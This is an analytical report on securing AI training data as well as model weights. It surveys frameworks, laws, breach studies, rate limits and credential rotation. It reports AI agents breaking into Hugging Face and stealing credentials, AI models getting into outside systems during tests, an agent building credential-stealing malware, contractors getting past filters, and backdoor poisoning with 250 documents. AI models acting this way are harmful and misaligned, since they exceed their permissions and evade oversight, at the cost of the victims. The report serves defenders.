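NIST's work on AI security is broader and unfinished. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues. The draft extends NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework is voluntary, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attackers who use AI.

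The general framework already covers credentials for people, programs and devices, and the protection of all stored data. A company that followed it properly would protect its training data without needing a separate chapter on the subject. But it would have to work out for itself which of its datasets matter most and whether the build job needs to read 30 datasets.

NIST held working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026 and is reviewing public comments, according to its *Cyber SI Profile*. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the project page now uses in most places instead of "AI".

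### Guidance that starts from the weights

The best-known work on securing model weights is a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It identifies 38 ways to attack model weights and defines five security levels, each matched to a stronger class of attacker than the last. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, places opportunistic criminals near the bottom of the range and well-resourced states at the top.

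*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes three of the levels. A level 1 system can keep out amateurs, level 3 is meant to keep out criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is meant to keep out a state that has made the company a priority target. Of the other two levels, level 2 covers professional hackers looking for easy victims, and level 4 covers the routine operations of the most capable states. In the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a separate group has begun turning level 5 into detailed requirements for data centres.

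RAND advises companies to keep model weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and to give as few people as possible access to the weights. The attacks it wants to prevent resemble those in the earlier cases. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces a list that includes attacks through software a company builds into its own code, attacks through vendors with access to information, and bribery of employees. Blocking these routes would also help protect a dataset, but only if the company took the same care with the systems that hold it.

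RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extends the approach to know-how, listing 44 ways to obtain a company's methods and proposing another five levels. Methods are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a thief may learn one from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. The rating guides that Mercor's contractors worked from are know-how of this kind.

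Training data has something in common with both. It consists of files, so permissions and network rules can protect it, but the files are scattered across data warehouses, laptops and suppliers' systems, much as know-how is. Neither set of levels binds anyone unless a company, customer or government adopts it.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic has published the most detail. In May 2025 it adopted stricter protections, called ASL-3, for its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the security standard "focuses on model weights" and leaves customer data and other intellectual property to the company's wider security programme.

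The standard is meant to stop criminals, corporate spies, terrorists, states that attack many organisations at once, and employees who have no access to systems that process the weights. It excludes states that single out Anthropic, and employees who have access to those systems or can request it.

Many of the measures apply across the company. Anthropic's staff log in with phishing-resistant hardware keys and get only the access their role requires. The company also divides its network into segments, which limits lateral movement, and allows only approved programs to run on its laptops, which should stop many infostealers. These measures also help protect training data on the same systems.

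Other measures protect only the weights. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. These controls would be hard to apply to all training data, because researchers need to look at examples every day. They could work for a few of the most expensive sets, or for permission to change data that has already passed review.

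Partners that host Anthropic's models must have equivalent security, but this requirement probably doesn't apply to a vendor that only writes training examples, since it hosts no model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview. The route stayed open for several weeks. This may have been the same episode that people connected with the Mercor breach. Nobody took weights or reached customer data, but it is unclear whether the contractors could read one another's work.

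Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also focuses on the theft of model weights. It recommends security roughly equal to RAND's level 4 for some more dangerous models, but only as an industry-wide standard, because Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting such recommendations alone.

The policy focuses more on tampering with training data than on copying it. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems, including training data that does not fit its constitution, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Anthropic's October 2026 roadmap sets a January 2027 target for moving towards this. Another goal, for July 2027, is to harden its systems against attempts to compromise "our model weights, model training, etc."

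The roadmap also reports that Anthropic stopped routinely checking a sample of its later-stage training data against the constitution. The check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. Dropping it on that basis is reasonable, although a sample would easily miss a few hundred poisoned documents.

Some of Anthropic's recent work on credentials should protect data more directly. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes cutting the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems holding weights or customer data. Internal services must now verify each other's identity before they communicate, so an intruder who takes over one cannot simply connect to the next. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work. According to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier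 model to address security* (2026), in November the company also delayed its next model by six weeks to work on safety and security, and its chief executive said the delay could grow if progress by January was not good enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties the company's commitments to what a model can do. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. A rule like this would require little of a company with a weak model, even if its training data were very sensitive.

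In August 2026 OpenAI began tightening network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI wanted to contain its own models after one got into outside systems during a test. Researchers presumably reach training data through some of the same systems, so the changes may also make the data safer.

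The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also focused their security measures on preventing the theft of model weights, and matched those measures to RAND's security levels.

### Which rules bind anyone

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to maintain adequate security for each model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can comply by following a voluntary code of practice or, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, by another method that satisfies the law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. It has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to know how strictly it will interpret "adequate".

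The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models that pose what the law calls systemic risk. According to ASIS International, it asks for protection throughout a model's life against unauthorised release, access or theft, by insiders as well as outsiders. An appendix lists general measures, such as multi-factor login and email filtering, and then specific ones for unreleased model weights.

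A regulator could argue that training is part of a model's lifecycle, so the systems that hold training data need protection too. That seems right where an intruder could use those systems to reach or corrupt the model. The argument that copying a dataset breaks the rule is weaker, since the model itself has not been taken. Data vendors fall outside the chapter unless they also provide such a model.

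California's law on frontier AI similarly requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights against people inside and outside the company. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it noted that developers could face fines for breaking their published commitments. Anthropic's framework under the law covers the protection of weights, and OpenAI (2026) published its own framework in May, designed to fit the EU code as well. If a developer included a promise about training data in its framework, that promise would presumably become enforceable, which gives developers a reason to leave it out.

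The strictest duties on training data probably come from laws that aren't specific to AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires appropriate security for personal data, and companies usually have 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator. American states have their own notification laws, which is why Mercor filed its letter in Massachusetts. These laws cover a contractor's passport or a user's conversation, but not a set of anonymous physics problems, even if it was expensive to produce.

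| Document or law | What it mainly protects | Attackers assumed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Data Security* guidance | Data used to train and run AI | Mostly people who tamper with data | None |
| NIST's draft profile | All of an organisation's systems and data | Any, including those using AI | None, and still a draft |
| RAND's 2024 levels | Weights | Amateurs at level 1, leading states at level 5 | None |
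| Anthropic's ASL-3 standard | Weights | Criminals, corporate spies, some insiders | Company policy |
| EU code of practice | The most capable models and their infrastructure | Outsiders and insiders | Voluntary way to meet a binding law |
| California's frontier AI law | Unreleased weights | Outsiders and insiders | Binding on large developers |

### The case for putting weights first

Weights are compact, expensive to make and ready to use. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, far less than the 360 tebibytes of a single monthly web crawl. Those 2 terabytes contain the result of all the computing and research behind the model. A thief with enough hardware could use stolen weights the same day, while one who took only the training data would still need the chips, engineers and money to train a model, and could have downloaded much of the data free.

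There is also a safety argument. Anthropic points out that someone running stolen weights on their own machines would escape its filters and monitoring, and could question the model indefinitely. The company's main concern is that the model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Stolen training data might contain dangerous facts, but unlike a model, it cannot answer follow-up questions or correct a beginner's mistakes.

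Weights are also easier to gather in one place than training data, and strict rules are easier to enforce at a few locations than across 70,000 datasets. The FAR.AI speaker said some researchers still keep weights on laptops, but expected companies to confine them increasingly to data centres. According to RAND's 2026 report, a company can centralise and secure its weights but not its know-how.

### The case for equal care over data

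The scattering of training data is also a reason to worry more about it. A laboratory may control every copy of its weights, but copies of its data are also held by vendors such as Mercor, which it cannot control. Each extra copy has its own logins, and a thief can reach the data by stealing any one of them.

Theft of training data also harms people who had no say in how the company protected it. Contractors cannot replace a recorded face or voice the way a laboratory can cancel a stolen key and train another model. Nevo argues that market forces alone will not make AI companies secure enough, even though the companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property. The argument seems even stronger for personal information, because other people bear much of the loss.

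Tampering weakens the distinction between protecting a model's weights and protecting its training data. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor, and a company that trained on such documents would be guarding weights that already contained the backdoor. Any plan to protect a model therefore has to cover who can change its training data. Expert-written examples may also stay useful longer than the model, since a laboratory can reuse them to train the next one.

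Most of the documents on weights are meant to prevent catastrophic misuse, and the case for prioritizing weights is convincing for that purpose. But it is a poor guide to a company's whole security budget. "Equal care" also doesn't have to mean the same care for every dataset. A customer's fine-tuning set needs protection from both tampering and reading, while a copy of the public web only needs protection from tampering.

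### Why limits on outgoing traffic miss small datasets

One of Anthropic's measures for weights is a limit on how fast data can leave the systems where they are stored. The aim is to make copying so slow that somebody notices before it finishes. This protects large collections much better than small ones, as some transfer times show. A connection of 1 gigabit per second carries 125 megabytes a second:

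38 terabytes ÷ 125 megabytes a second = 304,000 seconds ≈ 3.5 days

4 terabytes ÷ 125 megabytes a second = 32,000 seconds ≈ 9 hours

5 gigabytes ÷ 125 megabytes a second = 40 seconds

The largest figure is the private data that Microsoft's link exposed, followed by the data Lapsus$ claimed to have taken from Mercor. Five gigabytes can hold a very large collection of expert-written text. At 5,000 characters each, the 20,000 rated answers that cost a hypothetical laboratory $1,000,000 would take up only about 100 megabytes, which a thief could copy in less than a second.

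Now suppose the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, a hundredth of the speed. Every transfer takes 100 times as long:

38 terabytes: about 352 days

4 terabytes: about 37 days

2 terabytes, the trillion-weight model: about 18 days

5 gigabytes: about 67 minutes

The limit gives the company more than two weeks to notice that somebody is copying its model, but only about an hour to notice the theft of the 5 gigabytes. At Hugging Face, nobody responded to the alert for most of a weekend. A patient thief could also spread the 5 gigabytes over 30 days, at about 15 kilobits per second, which would be very hard to distinguish from a company's ordinary traffic. Text compresses well, so the real transfer could be even smaller.

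A tighter limit would eventually interfere with normal work. Anthropic has considered going further by cutting some systems off from outside networks entirely. In May 2026 it doubted this was feasible within one or two years, but by October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Isolation suits a finished model better than training data, because new data keeps arriving from crawlers, vendors and customers.

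For a small dataset, controls on where data can go and who can read it matter more than limits on transfer size. Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, which could stop a 100-megabyte transfer as easily as a 2-terabyte one. The weak point is then any exception to the block. The Trivy malware, for example, could send credentials out through GitHub. Security teams can also set alerts for unusual reading instead of unusual traffic, such as an account opening datasets it has never used before.

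None of this covers the copy on a vendor's servers, where the laboratory sees neither the reading nor the traffic.

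## How far these intrusions differ from ordinary ones

Most of the earlier cases would look familiar to a security team at a bank or a hospital, at least until the intruders reached the data. The table compares these cases, except the 2024 emails to OpenAI's staff, which OpenAI says failed.

| Case | First credential | How outsiders got it | Lateral movement | Data confirmed taken | Standard control missing |
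|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's storage link, 2023 | Signed sharing link | Public GitHub page | None known | None known | Short expiry and narrow access |
| Hugging Face tokens, 2023 | API tokens | Public code | None needed | One private model, in a researchers' test | Cancelling leaked keys |
| Snowflake customers, 2024 | Passwords | Infostealers | None needed | Call records, bank details and other business data | Second factor at login |
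| Mixpanel, 2025 | Not disclosed | Phishing text message | Not disclosed | Contact details of OpenAI's customers | Probably phishing-resistant login |
| Mercor, 2026 | Trivy's access token | Mistake in an automated job's settings | Through two software projects, then unclear | Some files, including personal information | Complete rotation and fixed software versions |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | User credentials, then a job's secrets | Public dataset, then a software flaw | From one job to several clusters | Private code and what were probably test answers | Narrow permissions for programs |
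| Fireworks, early October 2026 | Internal credentials | Not disclosed | Probably into Uber's cloud storage | Some customers' secrets and datasets affected | Not disclosed |
| Fireworks, late October 2026 | None known | Through a hosting provider | From the provider to development machines | More customer data affected | Not disclosed |
| Cursor, 2026 | Read-only storage key | From Fireworks, by Cursor's account | From coding records to internal tools | Coding records | Removing credentials from shared records |

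Cursor's coding records are the only loss here that a company has described as material it could train on. The table can't show how common such thefts are, because it includes only cases that somebody noticed and published, and nearly all of them were chosen because they involved a credential.

### How intrusions usually begin

Two of the three best-known yearly studies now find that more intrusions begin with a software flaw than with a stolen credential. In one of them, Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report, the latest shares are 31% for software flaws and 13% for credential abuse (Underhill, *2026 Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Stolen credentials had led in all the earlier editions (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Verizon's researchers attribute the change more to companies falling behind with updates than to attackers using AI (CPO Magazine, *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, 2026).

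Software flaws accounted for 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). Telephone phishing was second at 11%, while email phishing fell to 6% from 14% a year earlier. Stolen credentials fell to 9% from 16% in 2024, according to SecurityWeek.

IBM's yearly study of breach costs instead found that phishing was the most common way in, for the fourth year running, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Enzoic, a company that sells protection against stolen passwords, says the study put phishing by voice and text message at 17% of attacks.

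The times to detection differ even more. The median intrusion in Mandiant's data lasted 14 days before anyone detected it, up from 11 the year before. The average breach in IBM's data took 247 days to identify and contain, according to ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026).

### Why the figures disagree

The three studies cover different organisations. Verizon pools data on breaches and incidents from many contributors. Mandiant counts only its own investigations, so its sample leans towards victims who could afford to hire it. IBM's study covers 602 organisations that had suffered a breach, according to *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026).

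The sample can change the result even within one company. IBM also has investigators who respond to break-ins, and they found that software flaws accounted for 40% of the incidents they saw in 2025, ahead of phishing, according to a post on jcmunera.pages.dev.

Mandiant counts access that one group passes to another separately, as "prior compromise". This category made up 10% of cases and probably includes some that began with stolen passwords. Mandiant's percentages also leave out cases where nobody could tell how the intruder got in, as Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* explains for the telephone figure. Stolen credentials could be overrepresented among these cases, because a login with a correct password may leave less evidence than a crashed program.

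All of these percentages describe only the first step. The July intrusion at Hugging Face would count as a software flaw, although the agents relied on credentials for nearly everything they did afterwards. ASIS International (2025) lists the methods attackers used in the breaches in Verizon's 2025 edition, including ransomware at 44%, stolen credentials at 32%, software flaws at 18% and phishing at 14%. The full list adds up to more than 100%, so one breach can appear under several methods. Because the 13% in the 2026 edition counts only first steps, the gap between it and that 32% does not show that credential theft has collapsed.

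Verizon also counts an event as a breach only if an unauthorised person is confirmed to have received data. Many of the 165 organisations that Mandiant and Snowflake notified might not count as breached by that definition, since their data was only "potentially exposed".

Part of the gap in detection times comes from using a median in one study and an average in the other. Suppose five intrusions last 2, 5, 14, 90 and 700 days:

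median = 14 days

average = 811 ÷ 5 ≈ 162 days

One very long intrusion raises the average but barely changes the median. IBM also counts the time a company takes to contain a breach after noticing it, which can be months.

In IBM's figures, breaches through valid accounts took 243 days to identify and contain, four days less than the average for all breaches. The figures don't show that thieves who log in with a real account stay hidden longer than others.

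The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted about four and a half days, counting the agents' preparation elsewhere, and the one at Mercor lasted six. At Snowflake, 39 days passed between the first activity Mandiant found and the day Snowflake says it became aware. These times are fairly ordinary by Mandiant's measure, though they exclude any theft of training data that nobody has noticed.

### Why nobody has a rate for training-data theft

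None of the three studies appears to count training data separately. IBM sorts stolen data by type, and 52% of breaches included customers' personal information. An insurer's fine-tuning set of claims letters would presumably fall into that category, while a set of expert-written physics problems might count as intellectual property or go unreported.

Attackers have stolen material related to AI training data. In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant worked on several extortion cases in which attackers had stolen proprietary models, source code and prompts from technology, healthcare and media companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). One healthcare company lost drug research along with a model. "Several" is too vague to calculate a rate from, and extortion cases include only thefts that the attacker revealed to the victim.

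IBM measures one attack on training data, model inversion, in which an attacker queries a model and uses its outputs to reconstruct some of the data it was trained on. The attacker steals no files and needs access only to the model, so a company could secure every dataset and still be exposed. These incidents cost an average of $6.07 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches.

### The argument that ordinary practice is enough

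In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. It said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC also said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

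Security companies drew similar conclusions from the intrusion at Hugging Face. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* finds nothing new in the agents' techniques, and Elastic calls the path they took familiar. Both companies sell defences against familiar attacks, which gives them an interest in saying so, but the evidence supports their conclusion. According to Delinea, Anthropic later disclosed that three Claude models had got into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, with techniques as basic as exploiting weak passwords.

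SANS places more emphasis on what was new. It calls the intrusion the first publicly documented attack with no human in the loop, and notes that such an attacker does not pause between stages or tire after repeated failures. This is compatible with Kaspersky's view, because the agents could use old techniques and still wear down a defence that assumes the attacker will eventually stop to rest.

IBM's figures offer a rough test of whether ordinary controls help. About one in five organisations in its study had a breach involving their AI models or applications, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. Across the whole study, only 40% said they used access controls on AI models and data. If both figures refer to the same controls:

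without controls: (20% × 92%) ÷ 60% ≈ 31% had an AI-related breach

with controls: (20% × 8%) ÷ 40% = 4%

The controls alone almost certainly don't explain a difference this large. Companies that restrict access to their AI systems probably take more care elsewhere too, and IBM may have asked about slightly different things in the two questions. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* traces the problem to mundane causes involving identities, APIs and cloud settings, which companies have struggled with for years.

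The weakness of the NCSC's argument is that it describes what would happen if companies followed good practice everywhere. Microsoft's scanner found the company's storage link, but somebody marked the result as a false alarm. Hugging Face had network restrictions, narrow cloud permissions and software that recognised the attack. Neither company was careless about everything. After a breach it is easy to name the control that would have stopped it, but beforehand a company has to keep thousands of settings correct while engineers change things.

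Good practice may also be getting more demanding. On 1 December, a week after that statement, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI changes the risk for all organisations. Two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The agency advises exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing updates within hours. The two statements are consistent because the first concerns attacks on real organisations and the second concerns what the best models can do. But a company that takes two weeks to install an update would fall short of the new advice, even though it might have been following good practice a few years ago.

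### What is particular to AI work

AI researchers often need broad access. A payroll clerk opens the same few tables every month, so an administrator can set the clerk's permissions once. A researcher investigating why a model gives bad legal advice may have to search datasets that nobody would have listed in advance. Medical researchers and fraud investigators have much the same problem. Temporary access helps all of them, but it adds delay, and AI companies are in a hurry.

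Training data also tends to exist in many copies. Engineers filter a dataset, remove duplicates, mix it with other data and convert it into a form the model can read, and they often keep the result of each stage in case they need to go back. If three teams each keep five stages, there are 15 copies. Ordinary companies have stray copies too, but they can usually identify the main database and protect it first. That is harder with training data, because an early copy may contain names that a later stage removed, while the final copy contains most of the company's work.

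The use of outside workers is a smaller difference than it seems, because companies have long given call-centre staff access to customer records. Odido lost the data of more than six million people through one support agent. But a data worker's account can usually add to the data as well as read it, because the job requires both. An intruder who takes over an answer rater's account can therefore submit bad ratings without extra permissions.

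Datasets that run code also have counterparts outside AI. Kaspersky lists other services that process strangers' files, including document converters and image tools, and recommends isolating them all. AI teams load strangers' files more often than most people, however. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 a Hugging Face account published a credential-stealing program disguised as a small Llama model. The AI agent that built the program accidentally ran it on its own machine 14 seconds after uploading it. Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories the same day, and the researchers who found them knew of no other victim.

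The most important difference is how long tampering can go unnoticed. If an intruder changes the bank details on an invoice, the unpaid supplier will complain within weeks. A poisoned dataset may have no effect until a company trains a model on it, and a backdoor may stay inactive even after training until somebody uses the trigger.

The evidence may be gone by the time anyone notices a problem. Many companies keep logs for 90 days, which Mandiant considers too short for intruders who stay hidden. It cites a group of related cases that lasted 393 days on average. Suppose an intruder edits a dataset in January, the laboratory trains on it in May and releases the model in July, and a user notices something odd in September. With 90-day logs, the record of the edit would have been deleted before training began.

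The damage is also harder to repair. An administrator who finds a false entry in a ledger can correct it and recalculate the totals. Correcting a dataset does not change a model already trained on it, so the laboratory has to train the model again or try to train out the resulting behaviour without being certain that it worked.

Ordinary tools can still detect some tampering. A laboratory can sign each dataset it approves, as the NSA guidance advises, check the signature just before training, and keep the relevant logs for two years. This would catch an edit made after approval, but not a bad example that came in through a contractor's account and passed review. On the public evidence, ordinary practice looks nearly sufficient against dataset copying but less so against tampering, where companies have to apply it to files they may never have thought to defend.

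### Automated credential theft by criminals

Criminals have also started to use AI agents to collect credentials. In a campaign that Google described in September 2026, an attacker broke into one organisation's cloud systems and used an AI coding chatbot and written instructions to build a set of cooperating agents there. The agents looked for other organisations' credentials and took thousands in under six hours, solving technical problems without human help. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's addresses.

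A larger campaign took over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers in ten days, as Fadilpašić (2026), in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*, reports. Most of it ran at the victims' expense. On average:

19,000 servers ÷ 240 hours ≈ 79 servers an hour

50,000 logins ÷ 19,000 servers ≈ 2.6 logins per server

Thieves who collect logins at this rate will probably pick up some that give access to training data, even if they aren't looking for it. They may never realize they have that access, but they can still sell the logins to someone who will look for the data.

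AI's role in this is easy to overstate. The credential stealer in LiteLLM needed only about 40 minutes on PyPI and no AI agents. Mandiant found that the median time between one group's break-in and another group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, mainly because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Google Cloud did not regard 2025 as the year AI directly caused breaches. According to SpyCloud, Verizon's data also suggests that attackers mostly use AI to do more of what they already did.

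Those studies mostly cover 2025, so they provide little evidence about the autumn of 2026. In its September report, which covers April to June, Google said it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face in July, after that period. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, expects that criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to", according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

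### What speed changes for rotation

Many companies replace credentials on a fixed schedule. If a thief is equally likely to take a key at any point in the cycle, the key will on average keep working for half a cycle after the theft:

replaced every 90 days: 45 days

replaced every 7 days: 3.5 days

replaced every hour: 30 minutes

A company that replaced its keys weekly instead of quarterly would do 13 times as much work, and the six-hour campaign would still have plenty of time. Frequent replacement helps against a thief who uses a key at once only if the key expires within minutes or hours, which requires a program to issue keys automatically. This is one reason LiteLLM's developers are moving to temporary publishing credentials.

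Scheduled replacement is still worthwhile against slower thieves, such as the Snowflake hackers or anyone who finds an old key in public code.

Short-lived credentials also don't help much if the intruder controls whatever issues them. At Hugging Face, the agents requested new tokens when they needed them and later made their own with a stolen signing key. A company that switches to hourly credentials has fewer keys to protect, but it has to protect them much better.

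Speed makes the biggest difference in an emergency. CISA's leaked cloud keys kept working for two days after the repository went offline, even though the agency knew exactly which file they were in. For the credentials that open the most data, a company needs to know beforehand what will break when it cancels them, so that the person on duty overnight can do it without calling a meeting. The easiest way to find out is to cancel them as a test when activity is low.

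### What speed changes for alerts

Nobody can respond to a minor alert in 22 seconds, so Mandiant advises companies to treat routine malware warnings as a sign of something worse to come, and to deal with the first infected machine before a second group starts work. This advice is sensible but hard to follow given how many false alarms most companies get.

Fast attackers leave more signs for defenders to detect. At Hugging Face, controls blocked many of the agents' early attempts over several days, but nobody investigated the blocked attempts. Kaspersky recommends automatically raising an alert's priority when blocked attempts pile up. Hundreds of failed logins across four systems in ten minutes are hardly ever innocent. The same is true when an internal machine's credential appears outside the company. One key registered 181 devices at Hugging Face without triggering an alert, and a limit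 of one device per key would have blocked the extra registrations without the need for one.

Software can also respond without waiting for a person, by suspending an account or slowing it down. The difficulty in AI work is that a training job normally reads entire datasets as fast as it can, which looks a lot like theft. Suppose a laboratory runs 2,000 jobs a day, its software wrongly stops 0.1% of them, and real intruders appear twice a year:

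wrong stops: 2,000 × 0.1% × 365 = 730 a year

wrong stops per real intrusion: 730 ÷ 2 = 365

If automatic security software stops two training runs a day, researchers will soon have it turned off. Its response has to be easy to reverse, such as blocking a job's outgoing traffic for an hour while the job keeps running. This would delay a thief without disrupting most training jobs, which don't need to send anything outside.

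These measures are designed to catch intruders who move quickly. Spies may be more interested in a laboratory's training data than criminals are, and Mandiant's espionage cases went undetected for a median of 122 days. A spy who reads one dataset a week through a researcher's account would not trigger an alert for sudden bursts of activity. To notice the spy, the laboratory would need to have kept several months of logs and compare what the account opened with what the researcher was working on.
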